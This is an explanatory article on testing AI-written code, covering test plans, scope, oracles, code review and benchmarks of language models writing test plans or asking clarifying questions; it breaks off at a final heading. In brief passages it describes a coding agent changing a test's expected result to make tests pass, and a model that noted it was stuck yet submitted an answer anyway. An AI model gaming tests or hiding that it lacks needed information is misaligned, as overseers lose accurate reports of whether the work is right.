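# Human Oversight of AI-Written Code: Test Planning, Test Scope and Review

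## What are test plans, test scope, oracles and code review?

Software testing checks whether a program does what its owners and users need, usually by running it and comparing the results with what was expected. In code review, someone other than the author reads a change before it joins the shared code. *Large Language Models for Software Testing* (Augusto, Bertolino and colleagues, 2025) reports that testing alone takes between 15% and 80% of a project's budget. This wide range probably reflects different ways of counting as well as different projects.

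Both practices developed for code that people wrote. Much new code now comes from coding agents, which are language models that edit files, run commands and propose changes with little step-by-step direction. AI generated 75% of Google's new code by April 2026, up from 50% the previous fall, with engineers approving it, according to Google's *Cloud Next ‘26* (2026). The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* (2026) reports that Anthropic's model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's production codebase as of May 2026. These figures each cover one company, and nobody has measured AI's share of new code across the industry, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026). Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied 718 firms and found that coding agents had made review a bottleneck.

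### Five steps

Verifying software involves five steps, whether a person or an AI wrote it. Teams rarely take them in order, and one engineer may go through all five in a few minutes.

1. Decide what to test. The team chooses which features, risks and platforms testing will cover and which it will leave out. That decision is the test scope.
2. Design the test cases. A test case is one check, consisting of a starting state, an input or action, and an expected result.
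3. Fix the expected results. Testers use the word oracle for whatever decides whether a program's observed result is correct. The oracle may be a specification (a statement, in prose or formal notation, of what the software should do), an older version of the program, or a person who knows the business.
4. Write and run the tests.
5. Judge what the results mean. A failed test may point to a fault in the program, but the test itself may also be wrong. A run without failures may only mean that the tests looked in the wrong places.

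Steps 2 and 3 draw on different knowledge, although they can look like one step because a test case includes an expected result. An engineer can think of an awkward situation without knowing what the program should do in it.

Automation handled most of step 4 long before language models arrived. Haldar and Capretz (2026), in *Automated test plan generation using large language models*, list the usual tools. Selenium and Cypress operate a web page as a user would, Appium does the same for phone apps, and JMeter puts a system under heavy load. TestRail and TestLink store test cases, and JIRA tracks defects. Automation also covered the mechanical part of step 5, comparing the observed result with the expected one. Some older techniques automated part of step 2. Symbolic execution, for instance, works out which inputs make a program follow each of its paths. None of the tools that Haldar and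 Capretz list produced a full test plan, with a scope, an approach and a schedule.

Language models have extended automation to earlier steps in the sequence. Augusto and colleagues cite work in which models generate test inputs, whole test cases and oracles, which belong to steps 2 and 3. Haldar and Capretz describe planning as largely unexplored by comparison.

### The refund example

Suppose a shop accepts refunds up to 30 days after delivery. A coding agent writes the function that decides refund requests, but the function counts the 30 days from the order date. A customer orders on day 0, receives the parcel on day 6 and asks for a refund on day 33. Only 27 days have passed since delivery, so the shop should accept, but the code counts 33 days and rejects the request.

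For this order, the rule and the code disagree only about requests made on days 31 to 36. Both accept earlier requests and reject later ones, so a test with a request on day 20 or day 40 will pass. If the test data puts order and delivery on the same day, as invented data easily may, the rule and the code agree about every request, and no request date will expose the fault.

Coverage is the share of code, or of a list of requirements, that a set of tests exercises. Engineers treat it with some caution, and the same two tests show why. The refund function has two branches. The day 20 test runs the one that accepts and the day 40 test runs the one that rejects. Together they cover all of the code but still miss the fault.

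A person or a model could notice the problem at several points. A tester deciding what to test might ask what happens to customers whose parcels arrive late, perhaps because late parcels caused complaints the year before. A model with access to those complaints could ask the same thing, and might well ask it without them, since slow delivery is a well-known problem. But if the team leaves delivery out of scope because the courier's system supplies the dates, they will find the fault in later steps only by luck.

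To design the test case, someone has to pick an order with a gap between purchase and delivery, and a request that falls inside the six days of disagreement. They also have to write the expected result, which can depend on where they get it. An engineer or a model that works from the shop's rule will write "accept", and the test will fail, as it should. One that works out the result by reading the function will write "reject". This creates a fault-enforcing test, which passes on the faulty code and fails once someone corrects it. Good oracles are often hard to find, and the code under test is a tempting substitute.

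The machine runs the test, but whoever writes it must fill in both an order date and a delivery date, and may stop to wonder which one counts.

The expected result was an acceptance and the actual result was a rejection, so someone has to decide which is wrong. A coding agent told to make every test pass could change the expected result. An engineer would more likely look up the refund policy, and might find that the terms of sale use the word "delivery" while the help page uses "purchase". Neither the engineer nor the agent can tell from the code which is correct, so whoever is responsible for the shop's refund policy has to decide.

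Once the team has corrected the function, it will probably keep the day 33 case as a regression test, which fails when a later change alters established behaviour. If the team had kept the version of the test that enforced the fault, it would fail when someone fixed the bug.

Code review is another chance to catch the error. The agent submits its work as a pull request, a proposed change that others review before it joins the shared code (Meta calls it a diff). The reviewer may be a colleague or an AI reviewer, a language model that comments on, approves or rejects pull requests. The faulty line subtracts the order date from the request date, which looks sensible. A reviewer who has the policy in mind will notice the error, but one who has never seen the policy has only the code and its passing tests to go by.

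### What a test plan contains

A test plan is a document in which a team says what it will test and how, who will do the work, in what order, and when enough testing has been done. Standard 29119-3, published jointly by three standards bodies (ISO/IEC/IEEE, 2021), gives a template meant to suit any organisation or project. The template has nine parts besides an overview. The entries on the right are invented examples of what the shop might write about refunds.

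| Part of the plan | A possible entry for the refund function |
|---|---|
| Context of testing | Refund decisions in the web shop, ahead of the spring release |
| Assumptions and constraints | The courier's delivery dates are correct; tests must not touch real payments |
| Stakeholders | Head of customer service, who owns the refund policy; the payments team |
| Testing communication | Testers report failures to the payments team the same day |
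| Risk register | Late parcels may cost customers a valid refund |
| Test strategy | Try each deadline with fast and slow deliveries; stop when no severe fault remains |
| Testing activities and estimates | Two days to write and run tests, half a day to repeat them after fixes |
| Staffing | One tester and one payments developer |
| Schedule | Finish on the Thursday before the release |

Few of these entries are in the code. A model that sees only the repository can guess that refunds carry a risk, but it can't determine who owns the policy or when the release is due. Under the standard, test cases go into a separate specification, and the actual results and the test result have separate headings. An incident report includes the problem's severity, as judged by the person who raised it.

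How much of this a team writes down depends on what it makes. The University of Edinburgh's *ISO 29119-3* summarises the standard's two contrasting worked examples for students. One is a company that builds soil-analysis equipment. A wrong reading could lead a farmer to use too much or too little fertiliser, so the company has to plan in detail and keep evidence of its testing. The other is an agile team, which works in short cycles and keeps much of its plan on story cards, brief notes that each describe one wanted behaviour. The team writes automated tests before the code, runs regression tests on features that a change may have affected, and counts a story as done only when no fatal or severe defect remains. Lesser defects become new stories.

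Even this lighter process ends with a person's approval. The team releases when the high-risk stories are done and the product owner, who is responsible for what the product should do, has accepted the remaining risks. Tests can show how many defects are open, but the product owner decides whether that number is tolerable.

### Testing and checking

Long before language models wrote tests, testers were arguing about how much of their work a machine could do. In 2009 Michael Bolton, who teaches software testing, proposed on the site DevelopSense that people were using the word "testing" for two activities, which he called checking and testing. Checking confirms something we already believe. It ends in a yes or a no, so a machine can decide it. Testing is a search for new information, in which the tester asks whether there is a problem, a question with no fixed set of answers. A passing check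 shows only that the program still works "within the scope of our expectations".

Bolton's example was a program that adds two numbers and accepts values from -99 to 99. Textbooks advise trying -99 and 99, which the program should accept, and -100 and 100, which it should reject. Bolton thought these checks so obvious and easy to automate that they hardly counted as tests. The equivalent for the shop would be one refund request 30 days after delivery and another 31 days after. That pair catches the fault if the parcel in the test data took six days to arrive, but misses it if the parcel arrived immediately. Someone investigating the shop might instead change the delivery date, notice that the refund deadline hasn't moved, and start wondering why. Designing each check based on the result of the last is called exploratory testing.

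Bolton conceded that the line between checking and testing is not sharp. A team is checking when it runs its thousands of automated checks to confirm that nothing has changed since yesterday, but it is looking for something new when it runs the same checks on thirty machines at once to see how the server handles the load.

*Testing and Checking Refined* (Bach and Bolton, 2013) revised the definitions and made the claim about people firmer. In the current wording, testing means "evaluating a product by learning about it through experiencing, exploring, and experimenting", and checking is "the mechanistic process of verifying propositions about the product". On this view, tools can carry out a check completely but can only support testing. James Bach told one reader that "programs will write themselves before testing is automated". The part about programs writing themselves has largely come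 true at Google and Anthropic.

Definitions cannot settle whether machines can test. Bach and Bolton hold that only humans learn in the fullest sense, so no machine would count as testing, whatever faults it found. Yet a coding agent that operates the shop, observes that the refund deadline has not moved and tries another delivery date does more than run a fixed assertion. How often it finds real faults matters more than whether its work is called testing.

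The programmer Brian Marick had earlier objected to the distinction, calling it a "power play" and asking which of the two words people would put "mere" in front of. Bolton, replying on DevelopSense, searched old posts and found no instance of "mere checking". Bach did use the phrase, in an answer to a reader's comment from 2019. Marick had a point about status, since a profession that defines its work as beyond machines has a stake in that definition. This is a reason to look at what people and models find, though it is not evidence that the profession is wrong.

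Most engineers, and most studies of language models, call both activities testing. The claim to examine is that planning, scope and the discovery of new failures need experienced people. Haldar and Capretz say explicitly that a test plan takes "substantial analytical effort from experienced test leads". The part about discovery comes from Bach and Bolton.

People might be needed for different reasons, however. A model may lack the ability to suspect that late parcels matter. It may have the ability but lack the information, because nobody showed it the refund policy. Or it may have both but lack the authority, as when the help page contradicts the terms of sale and someone at the shop has to choose. Better models may have the ability, and a copy of the policy supplies the information. The shop could also let a model choose between the two versions of its policy, but that would be a decision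 about who is responsible for refunds, which measuring the model's skill would not settle.

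## How well do language models write test plans?

Few researchers have asked a language model for a whole test plan, and papers that mention planning often mean something much narrower. The main exception is a study by Haldar and Capretz, which appeared in 2026 but used models from 2024, so its scores are weak evidence of how well current models write test plans.

Haldar and Capretz asked five models to plan the testing of three open-source web applications. The models were GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Mistral Large, Cohere's Command and a small version of Llama 3.1. The applications were OrangeHRM, a system for human-resources departments; ZenCart, which runs online shops; and Spring PetClinic, a small program that shows Java developers how to use the Spring framework. Each model received little more than the application's name, the address of its code repository and instructions about the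 format. The models did not open the repository, so whatever they knew about the applications came from their training. The researchers deliberately gave the models little information because test managers often have to draft a first plan before anyone has written detailed requirements.

### Filling in the standard's headings

Haldar and Capretz tried three prompts, all built around the ISO/IEC/IEEE template. In the minimal prompt, they named the standard and asked for all its sections without listing them. In a fuller prompt, they listed some of the sections and also asked for the application's main functions, with example test cases for each. In the longest prompt, they listed every heading. They report that the plans covered 38% of the standard's sections with the minimal prompt, 77% with the fuller one and 100% with the longest.

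These percentages do not match the table they come from. The printed totals are 15, 30 and 39 sections out of 39, but the table has only 35 rows, and the ticks add up to 18, 29 and 35, or 51%, 83% and 100%. More detailed prompts still produced more complete plans, though the minimal prompt did better than the paper reports. The table also combines five models and three applications in one column per prompt, so it is unclear how many plans had to contain a section for that section to get a tick.

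The 100% mainly shows that the models followed instructions, since they received a list of headings and wrote something under each one. The content varied a good deal between plans that a count of headings would score the same. In the plans for OrangeHRM, Gemini included connections to other companies' systems in the scope and Llama excluded them. Cohere's plan listed payroll generation among the items to test, although the researchers later found no menu entry for payroll reports in the version they had installed. When they gave GPT-4o the same prompt again, it sometimes emphasised different modules.

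The fuller prompt's plans lacked something more basic, a section on test scope. They also lacked the test basis, the documents from which testers derive their tests. The researchers still chose these plans for a practical trial, because the plans from the longest prompt did not reliably link the application's main functions to test cases. A test lead would want both a stated scope and test cases that follow from it, but none of the three prompts reliably produced both in the same plan.

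### Invented features and guessed hours

For the trial, Haldar and Capretz entered the generated test cases into TestLink and ran them by hand. They marked a case as passed if the function existed and worked, as blocked if they could not run it in their installation, and as failed if the application had no such function. A failure therefore meant a fault in the plan, rather than in the software as is usual. The trial had no category for a bug in a function that did exist. A pass rate of 100% means that the functions in the plan were real, but does not show whether the tests were good at finding faults.

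The table below gives the share of test cases aimed at missing functions, followed by the hours of testing that each model estimated.

| Model | Missing functions: PetClinic | ZenCart | OrangeHRM | Hours: PetClinic | ZenCart | OrangeHRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5 of 10 | 3 of 6 | 0 of 5 | 49 | 84 | 112 |
| Gemini 1.5 | 10 of 18 | 2 of 25 | 0 of 32 | 56–84 | 56 | 70 |
| Llama 3.1 | 10 of 12 | 1 of 4 | 0 of 15 | 60 | 42 | 28 |
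| Cohere | 6 of 8 | 2 of 7 | 0 of 3 | 49 | 56 | 86 |
| Mistral | 6 of 16 | 2 of 10 | 0 of 12 | 57 | 67 | 42 |

The results were worst for PetClinic. 83% of Llama's test cases targeted functions that the program does not have, as did 37 of the 64 cases across all five models. One of GPT-4o's cases added a new vet to the clinic, but the program can only display its list of vets. A real clinic would want to add vets, so a model with general information about clinics that had never seen this program could reasonably guess that the function exists.

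None of the 67 test cases for OrangeHRM failed. Haldar and Capretz suggest that the models had been exposed to more documentation for the two applications that real organisations use than for PetClinic, a demonstration with many functions simplified or left out. That seems plausible, but the lack of failures also depends on how they classified the results. They marked eight of Gemini's 32 cases as blocked, and mention that some functions, including employee training and payroll reports, were missing from the menus. Under a stricter rule, a few of these cases might count as invented. Some of the perfect scores also rest on few test cases. Cohere's plan had three for an application with more than 200,000 lines of code.

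The effort estimates were no more dependable. Llama estimated 60 hours for PetClinic, which has 1,644 lines of Java, and 28 hours for OrangeHRM, which is about 126 times as large. The researchers say the estimates from GPT-4o and Gemini grew with the size of the application. Their figures support this for GPT-4o and for Cohere, but not for Gemini, which gave PetClinic at least as many hours as the larger ZenCart. Estimates that grow with size could still be wrong, since nobody recorded how long full testing of these applications takes and lines of code are only a rough guide to it. The models had no line counts and no information about the team, so a human test lead with the same input would also have had to guess.

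The International Software Testing Qualifications Board (ISTQB), which certifies testers, teaches its candidates to expect such errors. Its *Certified Tester Specialist Level Testing with Generative AI (CT-GenAI) Syllabus* (Ahmad, Bazzana and colleagues, 2025) lists test planning and prioritising test cases among the tasks in which models can reason wrongly. In one exercise, trainees give several models a planning problem, such as estimating test effort, and compare the answers with the exact result. According to the syllabus, models make these errors because they lack true logical reasoning and rely on pattern matching. It cites a 2024 paper for this explanation, which fits current models poorly. ISTQB has since released version 1.1, a minor update that clarifies some material on risk and adds context about agents.

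Elsewhere in the syllabus, Ahmad and colleagues recommend using models to rank what to test first, provided that the team supplies the likelihood and impact of each possible failure. But a team that knows how likely a late parcel is to cost a customer a refund, and how much that would hurt the shop, has already done most of the difficult work, because ranking the risks is comparatively easy.

### When people supply the scope

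In *Using LLMs to Bridge the Gaps in QA Test Plans at Firefox*, Pangas, Mujahid and colleagues studied a much more realistic case. They asked GPT-4 Turbo to write test plans for eight features that Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, was still developing. A test plan at Mozilla is a list of high-level test cases, typically 10 to 30 per feature, so the model did not have to write a schedule, staffing plan or risk register.

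The model also didn't have to decide what to test. For each feature, the researchers gave it a description, the scope of testing and three earlier test plans by Mozilla's staff as examples, then asked once for 25 test cases. The features were available only in Nightly, Firefox's experimental version, and the descriptions and scopes were not public, so the model could not have learned the answers in training.

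The lead quality-assurance engineer for each feature sorted the results:

| Verdict | Test cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| New, valid and relevant | 54 | 27% |
| Already in the team's plan | 101 | 50.5% |
| Invalid | 29 | 14.5% |
| Unsuitable for other reasons | 16 | 8% |

One of the researchers sorted the same 200 cases separately and agreed almost completely with the engineers (a kappa of 0.91, where 1 is perfect agreement).

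The model's new test cases were sensible ones that the team had not listed. For a feature that moves a playing video into a small floating window when the user changes tabs, the model suggested trying videos that require a login or a subscription. For a feature that translates selected text, it suggested checking websites that take over the browser's right-click menu. One invalid test case also gave the engineers an idea for stress-testing the browser's history. For another feature, they replaced some of their own test cases with the model's, which they found clearer.

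The number of new test cases differed widely between features. The floating video window and a feature that restores Firefox after a Mac restarts each yielded 12 new cases out of 25. A feature that stops websites from trapping users who press the back button yielded none. Pangas and colleagues think features with many possible interactions gave the model more opportunities to suggest new cases.

The model did worst on a feature involving "beforeinput", a signal that a browser sends just before typed text changes the page. A separate signal, "input", follows the change. Of the model's 25 test cases for this feature, 13 were invalid, half of them because the model wrongly assumed that web pages always use the two signals together. This mistake came from a gap in technical knowledge, and a current model given a clear description would probably avoid it.

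Other errors involved tests outside the scope of the assignment. Six test cases for the back-button feature covered Firefox on Android, although the team was testing the desktop version. Several cases measured performance, for instance on different kinds of network connection. These were reasonable tests, but the team was doing functional testing, which checks whether a feature works, not how fast it is. Four cases for the Mac feature covered restoring sessions in general, but the team wanted to know what happens after an update.

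It is hard to say whether these errors reflect a lack of ability or a lack of information. The model may have disregarded a written scope that excluded Android and performance, or the scope may not have mentioned them because everyone on the team already knew they were excluded, leaving the model no way to find out. Pangas and colleagues do not separate the two possibilities, though they stress the need for clear descriptions. Either way, people at Mozilla had settled the scope before the model began, so the 27% does not measure how well the model would have chosen one.

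The figures have two further limits. First, the 50.5% is a share of the model's test cases, not of Mozilla's. Several of the 101 may match the same human test case, and the paper doesn't report how many human cases the model missed. Second, the engineers judged the 54 new cases by reading them. They valued the ideas, but the paper doesn't report how many bugs those ideas uncovered.

### What models leave out

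Two benchmarks from 2026 do count omissions, and both used newer models. 吉川, 谷﨑 and colleagues (2026) presented *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Test Analysis and Test Design* at JaSST, a Japanese symposium on software testing. They started with about 50 human-written test cases for each of two web applications, a test management tool and an employee lookup system. From these they made three lists for each application: single test viewpoints, combinations of viewpoints, and the defects the test cases could detect.

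A viewpoint is a single thing worth checking. For the refund function, one viewpoint would be "the parcel took six days" and another would be "the request comes close to the deadline". The function's fault shows up only when a test combines the two.

吉川 and colleagues gave GPT-5 and three versions of GPT-5.1 an operating manual or a design document and a deliberately simple prompt. Nearly everything the models proposed was valid, with precision between 83% and 100%. Recall, the share of the valid items that a model found, was much lower. The researchers report it as a range together with accuracy, a related measure:

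| | Test management tool | Employee search |
|---|---|---|
| Single viewpoints | 38–53% | 51–62% |
| Combinations and detectable defects | 25–37% | 31–47% |

The models did better on single viewpoints than on combinations or concrete test cases, but even the best model missed more than a third of the single viewpoints. High precision makes these omissions easy to overlook, because a reader who finds little to cross out may well conclude that the list is complete. The engineers at Mozilla, by contrast, could see the Android tests and delete them.

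The scoring was fair to the models in one respect, because reviewers accepted good ideas that the human testers had not thought of. But the researchers ran each model only once, and a better prompt might have produced more good ideas. They also judged, without running any tests, which defects the tests could detect. 吉川 and colleagues conclude that the models have not reached human ability, but the study does not quite establish this. The answer key came from human test cases, and two experienced testers working separately would also miss some of each other's ideas, yet no second group of testers tried to reproduce the key.

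The other benchmark, *WebTestBench* (Kong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), had agents carry out their test plans as well as write them. It used 100 web applications that an AI tool had built from written instructions. An agent first turned each instruction into a checklist of test cases, then worked through the list in a browser, clicking and typing as a user would. Human annotators had prepared their own checklist for each application and recorded which items failed.

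The ten models the researchers tested covered between 60% and 66% of the human checklists. They did best on functions, covering 76% to 83%, mostly because the instructions mention these explicitly. They covered only 40% to 54% of the constraints that the instructions left unstated. For example, people who ask for a booking system usually expect it to prevent two people from booking the same meeting room for overlapping times, but they rarely write this down.

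Agents working from model-written checklists missed most of the real defects. GPT-5.1 had the best overall score, an F1 of 26.4% (a measure that combines precision and recall), and it found a third of the defects. About three out of four of its reports concerned something that worked. When Kong and colleagues gave the agents the human checklist instead, GPT-5.1 found 63% of the defects. The agent, the browser and the applications were the same, so the quality of the checklist made a large difference, but the agent still missed more than a third of the defects with the right list.

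The comparison somewhat favours the human annotators. They adjusted their checklists after using the applications, whereas the agents had to write theirs from the instruction alone. The agents also got no credit for valid tests outside the human list. An agent that explored an application before writing its checklist might have closed part of the gap. The benchmark's models, which included Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, are no longer the newest.

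### Agents with access to the code

Current coding agents can read a repository and run the product, which should prevent many of the errors described above. An agent that opened PetClinic would quickly discover that users can't add a vet. It could count the lines of code before estimating hours, and it might learn from the repository which platform a feature is for. Researchers have built several such systems in 2026, and some include a component with "planner" in its name, but these components produce something narrower than a test plan.

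In *LLM-based Low-Level Integration Test Generation for Java* (2026), a planner identifies paths through the code that the existing tests do not reach and writes a "test plan" for reaching them. The plan names the method to test, the set-up steps and the expected gain in coverage. Because the uncovered code determines what to test, the planner does not need to weigh risks against each other. TestAgent, the system in *Multi-Agent LLM Collaboration for Unit Test Generation via Human-Testing-Inspired Workflows* (2026), has a "requirement planner" that works out what a piece of code should do before another agent writes the tests. Its tests reached 88.85% line coverage on Python projects, which is a good result for unit tests, which check small pieces of code in isolation. But as the refund function showed, tests can run every line and still miss the fault.

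*An Agent-Based Approach for Automating Behavior-Driven Development* (2026) comes closer to planning in the usual sense. In behaviour-driven development, a team describes each wanted behaviour as a short scenario and then connects the scenarios to code. Ordinary software first collects the facts it can reliably extract from the repository, such as the programming language, the dependencies and the steps of each scenario. The model then chooses a strategy and lists the project's particular pitfalls. This division of labour seems sensible because it leaves less to guesswork. But the scenarios exist before the agent starts, so someone else has already decided which behaviours matter.

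The agents in *WebTestPilot* (2026) test four live web applications for bugs. Here too, the researchers decided what the agents should test, by extracting 100 requirements from the applications' user documentation.

As of December 2026, no published study seems to have tested how well a current agent writes a full test plan when it has the repository, the running product and the team's own records. Such an agent would probably do far better than the models of 2024, but how much better is unknown.

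### How testers use models

*Software Testing with Large Language Models* (Santana, Magalhaes and de Souza Santos, 2025) reports interviews with 15 testers, held between October 2024 and January 2025. The testers mostly used models for smaller jobs than test planning. Eight had used them to create test cases, seven to write or improve automated tests, and five for documentation, a category that includes templates, reports and plans for running tests. No category covered deciding what to test.

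The testers generally decided on an objective before they wrote a prompt. They then refined the prompt over several attempts and reviewed the output before using it. One described the result as a skeleton to adjust. Nine of the 15 had seen models produce wrong or invented material, which helps explain why the testers reviewed the output.

Seven raised confidentiality, which directly affects planning. One tester pastes in only the parts of a user story that contain no sensitive data. The shop's complaints about late parcels would help a model work out where to look, but they are full of customers' names and addresses, and a tester who can't share them gets a plan that doesn't take them into account. Some teams remove personal details or run a model on their own servers, but these solutions take effort and sometimes permission.

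The testers disagreed about how the convenience affects them. One praised the productivity gain, saying "you don't waste time thinking too much". Another feared becoming unable to write even a simple scenario without AI. Both could be right, since the time saved may be when a tester would have noticed something missing.

Santana and colleagues conducted 15 interviews, too few to show how common any of this is. They contacted more than 45 people, but many declined because of confidentiality agreements or their employers' restrictions on AI. Haldar and Capretz cite a larger 2024 survey in which 40% of respondents used models in the early phases of testing. That figure combines plan writing with requirements analysis and test design, so the share for planning alone is unknown.

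### Checking a finished plan

If a model fills in all nine parts of the standard's template for the refund function, the plan will look much the same whether the model read the shop's policy or guessed it. A complete plan is good evidence that the model knows what a test plan contains, but very weak evidence that it has the shop's policy right. To check that, a reviewer has to compare the plan with sources outside it, such as the policy itself.

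Parts of the plan are quick to check. Anyone can open the shop and see whether the functions in the plan exist, and an agent with a browser could do this before a person reads the plan. Either could also check that each written rule in the refund policy has a test. Missing tests for unwritten rules are harder to find, because nothing in the plan shows that they are missing. Reading old complaints and records of past failures will probably uncover more of them than rereading the plan. The best check on the estimated hours is how long similar work took before.

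A model can propose the remaining entries, such as the scope and the rule for when to stop testing. These proposals may be good, but they aren't binding until the people responsible for the release accept them.

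## Why is deciding what to test hard to hand over to a model?

No team has time to test everything, so choosing a test scope mostly means deciding where to focus. Testers usually decide based on risk. They estimate how likely each part of the product is to fail and how much harm a failure would do, then test the riskiest parts most thoroughly. *A taxonomy of risk-based testing* (2019) treats risk as the guide for every phase of testing. Some teams build a formal model of their risks, while others keep a simple list with labels such as low, medium and high. Automated risk assessment is older than language models, and *A Taxonomy to Assess and Tailor Risk-based Testing in Recent Testing Standards* (2019) already has a category for it.

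### Expected loss

Suppose the shop has one day left for testing before a release, and its developers have changed both the payment system and the sales report export. A simple way to compare the two changes is by expected loss, which is the probability of a fault multiplied by the loss it would cause.

| Feature | Probability of a fault | Cost of the fault | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payments | 2% | $500,000 | $10,000 |
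| Report export | 20% | $5,000 | $1,000 |

Payments should be tested first, although the export is ten times as likely to be faulty. But if the planner, whether a person or a model, wrongly estimates the cost of a payment fault at $20,000, the expected loss for payments falls to $400 and the export is tested first. Any estimate below $50,000 would have the same effect.

A planner can estimate the probability partly from the code, using how much changed, how complicated it is and how often that module has broken before. The cost depends on the business, including how many orders the shop takes in a day, what the bank charges for mistakes, how soon someone would notice and whether the customers would come back. The same faulty line could cost one shop $20,000 and another $500,000.

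Expected loss is only a rough guide, because the planner needs to know how much of it a day of testing would remove. A day on payments that cut the probability of a fault from 2% to 1% would save $5,000 in expected loss, while a day on the export that cut the probability from 20% to 5% would save $750. But if the team has already tested payments heavily, another day might only lower the probability from 2% to 1.9%, saving $500, and the export would be the better choice. The calculation also ignores the shop's ability to absorb a loss. If the business could not survive losing $500,000, it should give payments more weight than expected loss alone would justify.

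### Four obstacles

A model that chooses what to test may lack the necessary ability, information or authority. It may also lack ground truth, because nobody has yet decided what the software should do.

| Obstacle | Example in the shop | What would remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Missing ability | The model has read the complaints about late parcels but does not connect them with the refund deadline | A better model |
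| Missing information | Nobody has told the model that the bank fines the shop for charging a customer twice | Access to records, or an answer from someone who knows |
| Missing ground truth | An order arrives in two parcels a week apart, and the shop has never decided which delivery starts the 30 days | A decision about the policy |
| Missing authority | The model works out that skipping the export leaves an expected loss of $1,000, but it cannot accept that loss for the shop | Permission from whoever answers for the loss |

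Access to company records gives a model much of the missing information, but some of it is never written down. A salesperson may have promised a large customer its report by eight on Monday morning, a lawyer may have given advice over the phone, and only the people who restart the server may know that it slows down every night. Better models and fuller records do not supply ground truth or authority, because both depend on someone making a decision.

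A single mistake can be hard to trace to a particular obstacle, as with the Android tests in the Firefox plans. Ability and information also overlap, because a capable model can identify a missing fact and request it.

### Do agents notice what they have not been told?

Most research on this question gives coding agents incomplete software requests and does not ask them to choose a test scope. It is still useful evidence because both tasks require the agent to notice a missing fact that would change its decision.

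Early results were poor. In *Ambig-SWE*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) had one model shorten 500 real bug reports into vague summaries and another, which had the full reports, play the user. The agents almost never asked questions unless the prompt encouraged it. In one experiment, the agents received a mix of vague and complete reports and were told they could ask if anything was unclear. Claude Sonnet 4 responded appropriately to 74% of the reports but asked nothing about 44% of the vague ones. This share of appropriate responses rose to 89% when the prompt stressed that questions were critical to success. Qwen 3 Coder, which was about as good at fixing bugs, never asked a question under any of the prompts. Requiring agents to ask questions improved performance on the vague reports by up to 74%.

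Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, made the gaps harder to see. Annotators planted three to five gaps in each of 300 programming and database tasks. Of these, 42% were missing facts, such as the definition of "quick" in a request to count "quick pit stops", 36% were ambiguous requests and 22% were contradictions. The agents could ask a simulated colleague, who answered only questions that addressed one of the gaps. The four models solved 75% to 89% of the tasks within three attempts when given all the information in advance, but 4% to 24% when they had to decide whether to ask.

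The two GPT models rarely noticed the gaps and carried on with wrong assumptions, while Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck, then submitted an answer anyway. But Trinh and colleagues trained a smaller model by rewarding relevant questions and penalising irrelevant ones, and it learned to ask better questions and solve more tasks. Training on database tasks also helped with programming tasks, which suggests that earlier models had too little practice at asking.

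Newer models have closed much of the gap. In early December 2026, Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* leaderboard had GPT-5.4 at 10%, GPT-6 Astra at 65%, Claude Fable 5.2 at 77% and the leading model, Muse Wonder 1.0, at 80%. Some of the improvement may come from training on the benchmark's 200 public tasks. But missing information still seems to cause models more trouble than difficult code does. On Scale Labs' SWE-Bench Pro V2, which gives agents complete descriptions of programming tasks, the best agents were solving about 99% of the tasks by October.

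HiL-Bench also makes asking unusually easy. The instructions tell the agent that a knowledgeable colleague is available, and the colleague answers at once. At the shop, by contrast, the only person who knows about the bank's fines may be away until Thursday.

In one of the experiments, Claude Opus 4.6 found 61% of the gaps in the database tasks when it could explore the database, but only 11% when it had just the written request. If a person or a model writes a test scope before opening the product, the scope will probably have similar gaps, so the team should expect to revise it once testing begins.

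### When there is nobody to ask

An agent with no colleague to ask has to infer unstated requirements from the code. *SWE-RPG* (Zhou, Chong and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 163 real changes to open-source projects. One request was to stop a program from stripping spaces when it imported tab-separated files. The request left out the requirement that comma-separated files keep working exactly as before. An experienced tester would probably test those files too, because the same code reads both kinds.

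Zhou and colleagues ran three coding agents, each with six different models. On average, the agents solved 31.5% of the tasks. For most combinations of agent and model, the most common reason for failure was that the agent had missed an implicit requirement. The researchers also compared what each agent considered while working with a reference plan for the change:

| Agent | Covered where to make the change | Covered constraints and validation | Solved the task |
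|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 79.7% | 41.6% | 32.8% |
| Codex | 65.6% | 37.1% | 28.5% |
| OpenCode | 43.8% | 24.8% | 33.0% |

Of these, constraints and validation are the closest to test scope, and all three agents covered less than half of them. OpenCode covered the least but solved slightly more tasks than the others (last column), so an agent may respect a constraint without mentioning it. That is good enough for writing code, but a test plan has to state what the team will check.

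Most of the hidden requirements in these projects were technical, and only about 13% concerned business rules. The results are therefore weak evidence of how well an agent would guess the cost of a payment fault.

### Separating ability from information

*SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) comes close to measuring the two obstacles separately. The benchmark's tasks are based on 100 real jobs from the freelance site Upwork, each worth at least $4,000. An agent received an incomplete request, could question a simulated client with no limit, and then built the software without further help. The researchers also ran two of their nine models with no questions allowed, and again with the complete requirements. The table shows the share of jobs in which the software passed every test.

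| Model | No questions | After questions | Complete requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 75% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 71% |

Without asking questions, GPT-5.6 Luna failed 94 of the 100 jobs. Missing information caused roughly 69 of those failures, which disappeared once the model had the complete requirements. The other 25 or so were failures of ability. Asking questions recovered 62% of the performance GPT-5.6 Luna had lost to missing information, and 52% for GLM-5.3 Flash.

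Stronger models did better. GPT-6 Astra delivered working software for 67% of the jobs and scored 87.5% when the researchers questioned it about what the client wanted. But even when the client had fully explained an initially hidden requirement, agents later gave wrong answers about it in 3% to 6% of cases, depending on the model.

Agents also ask questions in everyday use. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports, from Anthropic's own data, that Claude Code asks questions more than twice as often on the most demanding tasks. On complex tasks, it pauses to ask more often than people interrupt it. These figures are encouraging, but they do not measure whether it asked the right questions.

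### When nobody has decided

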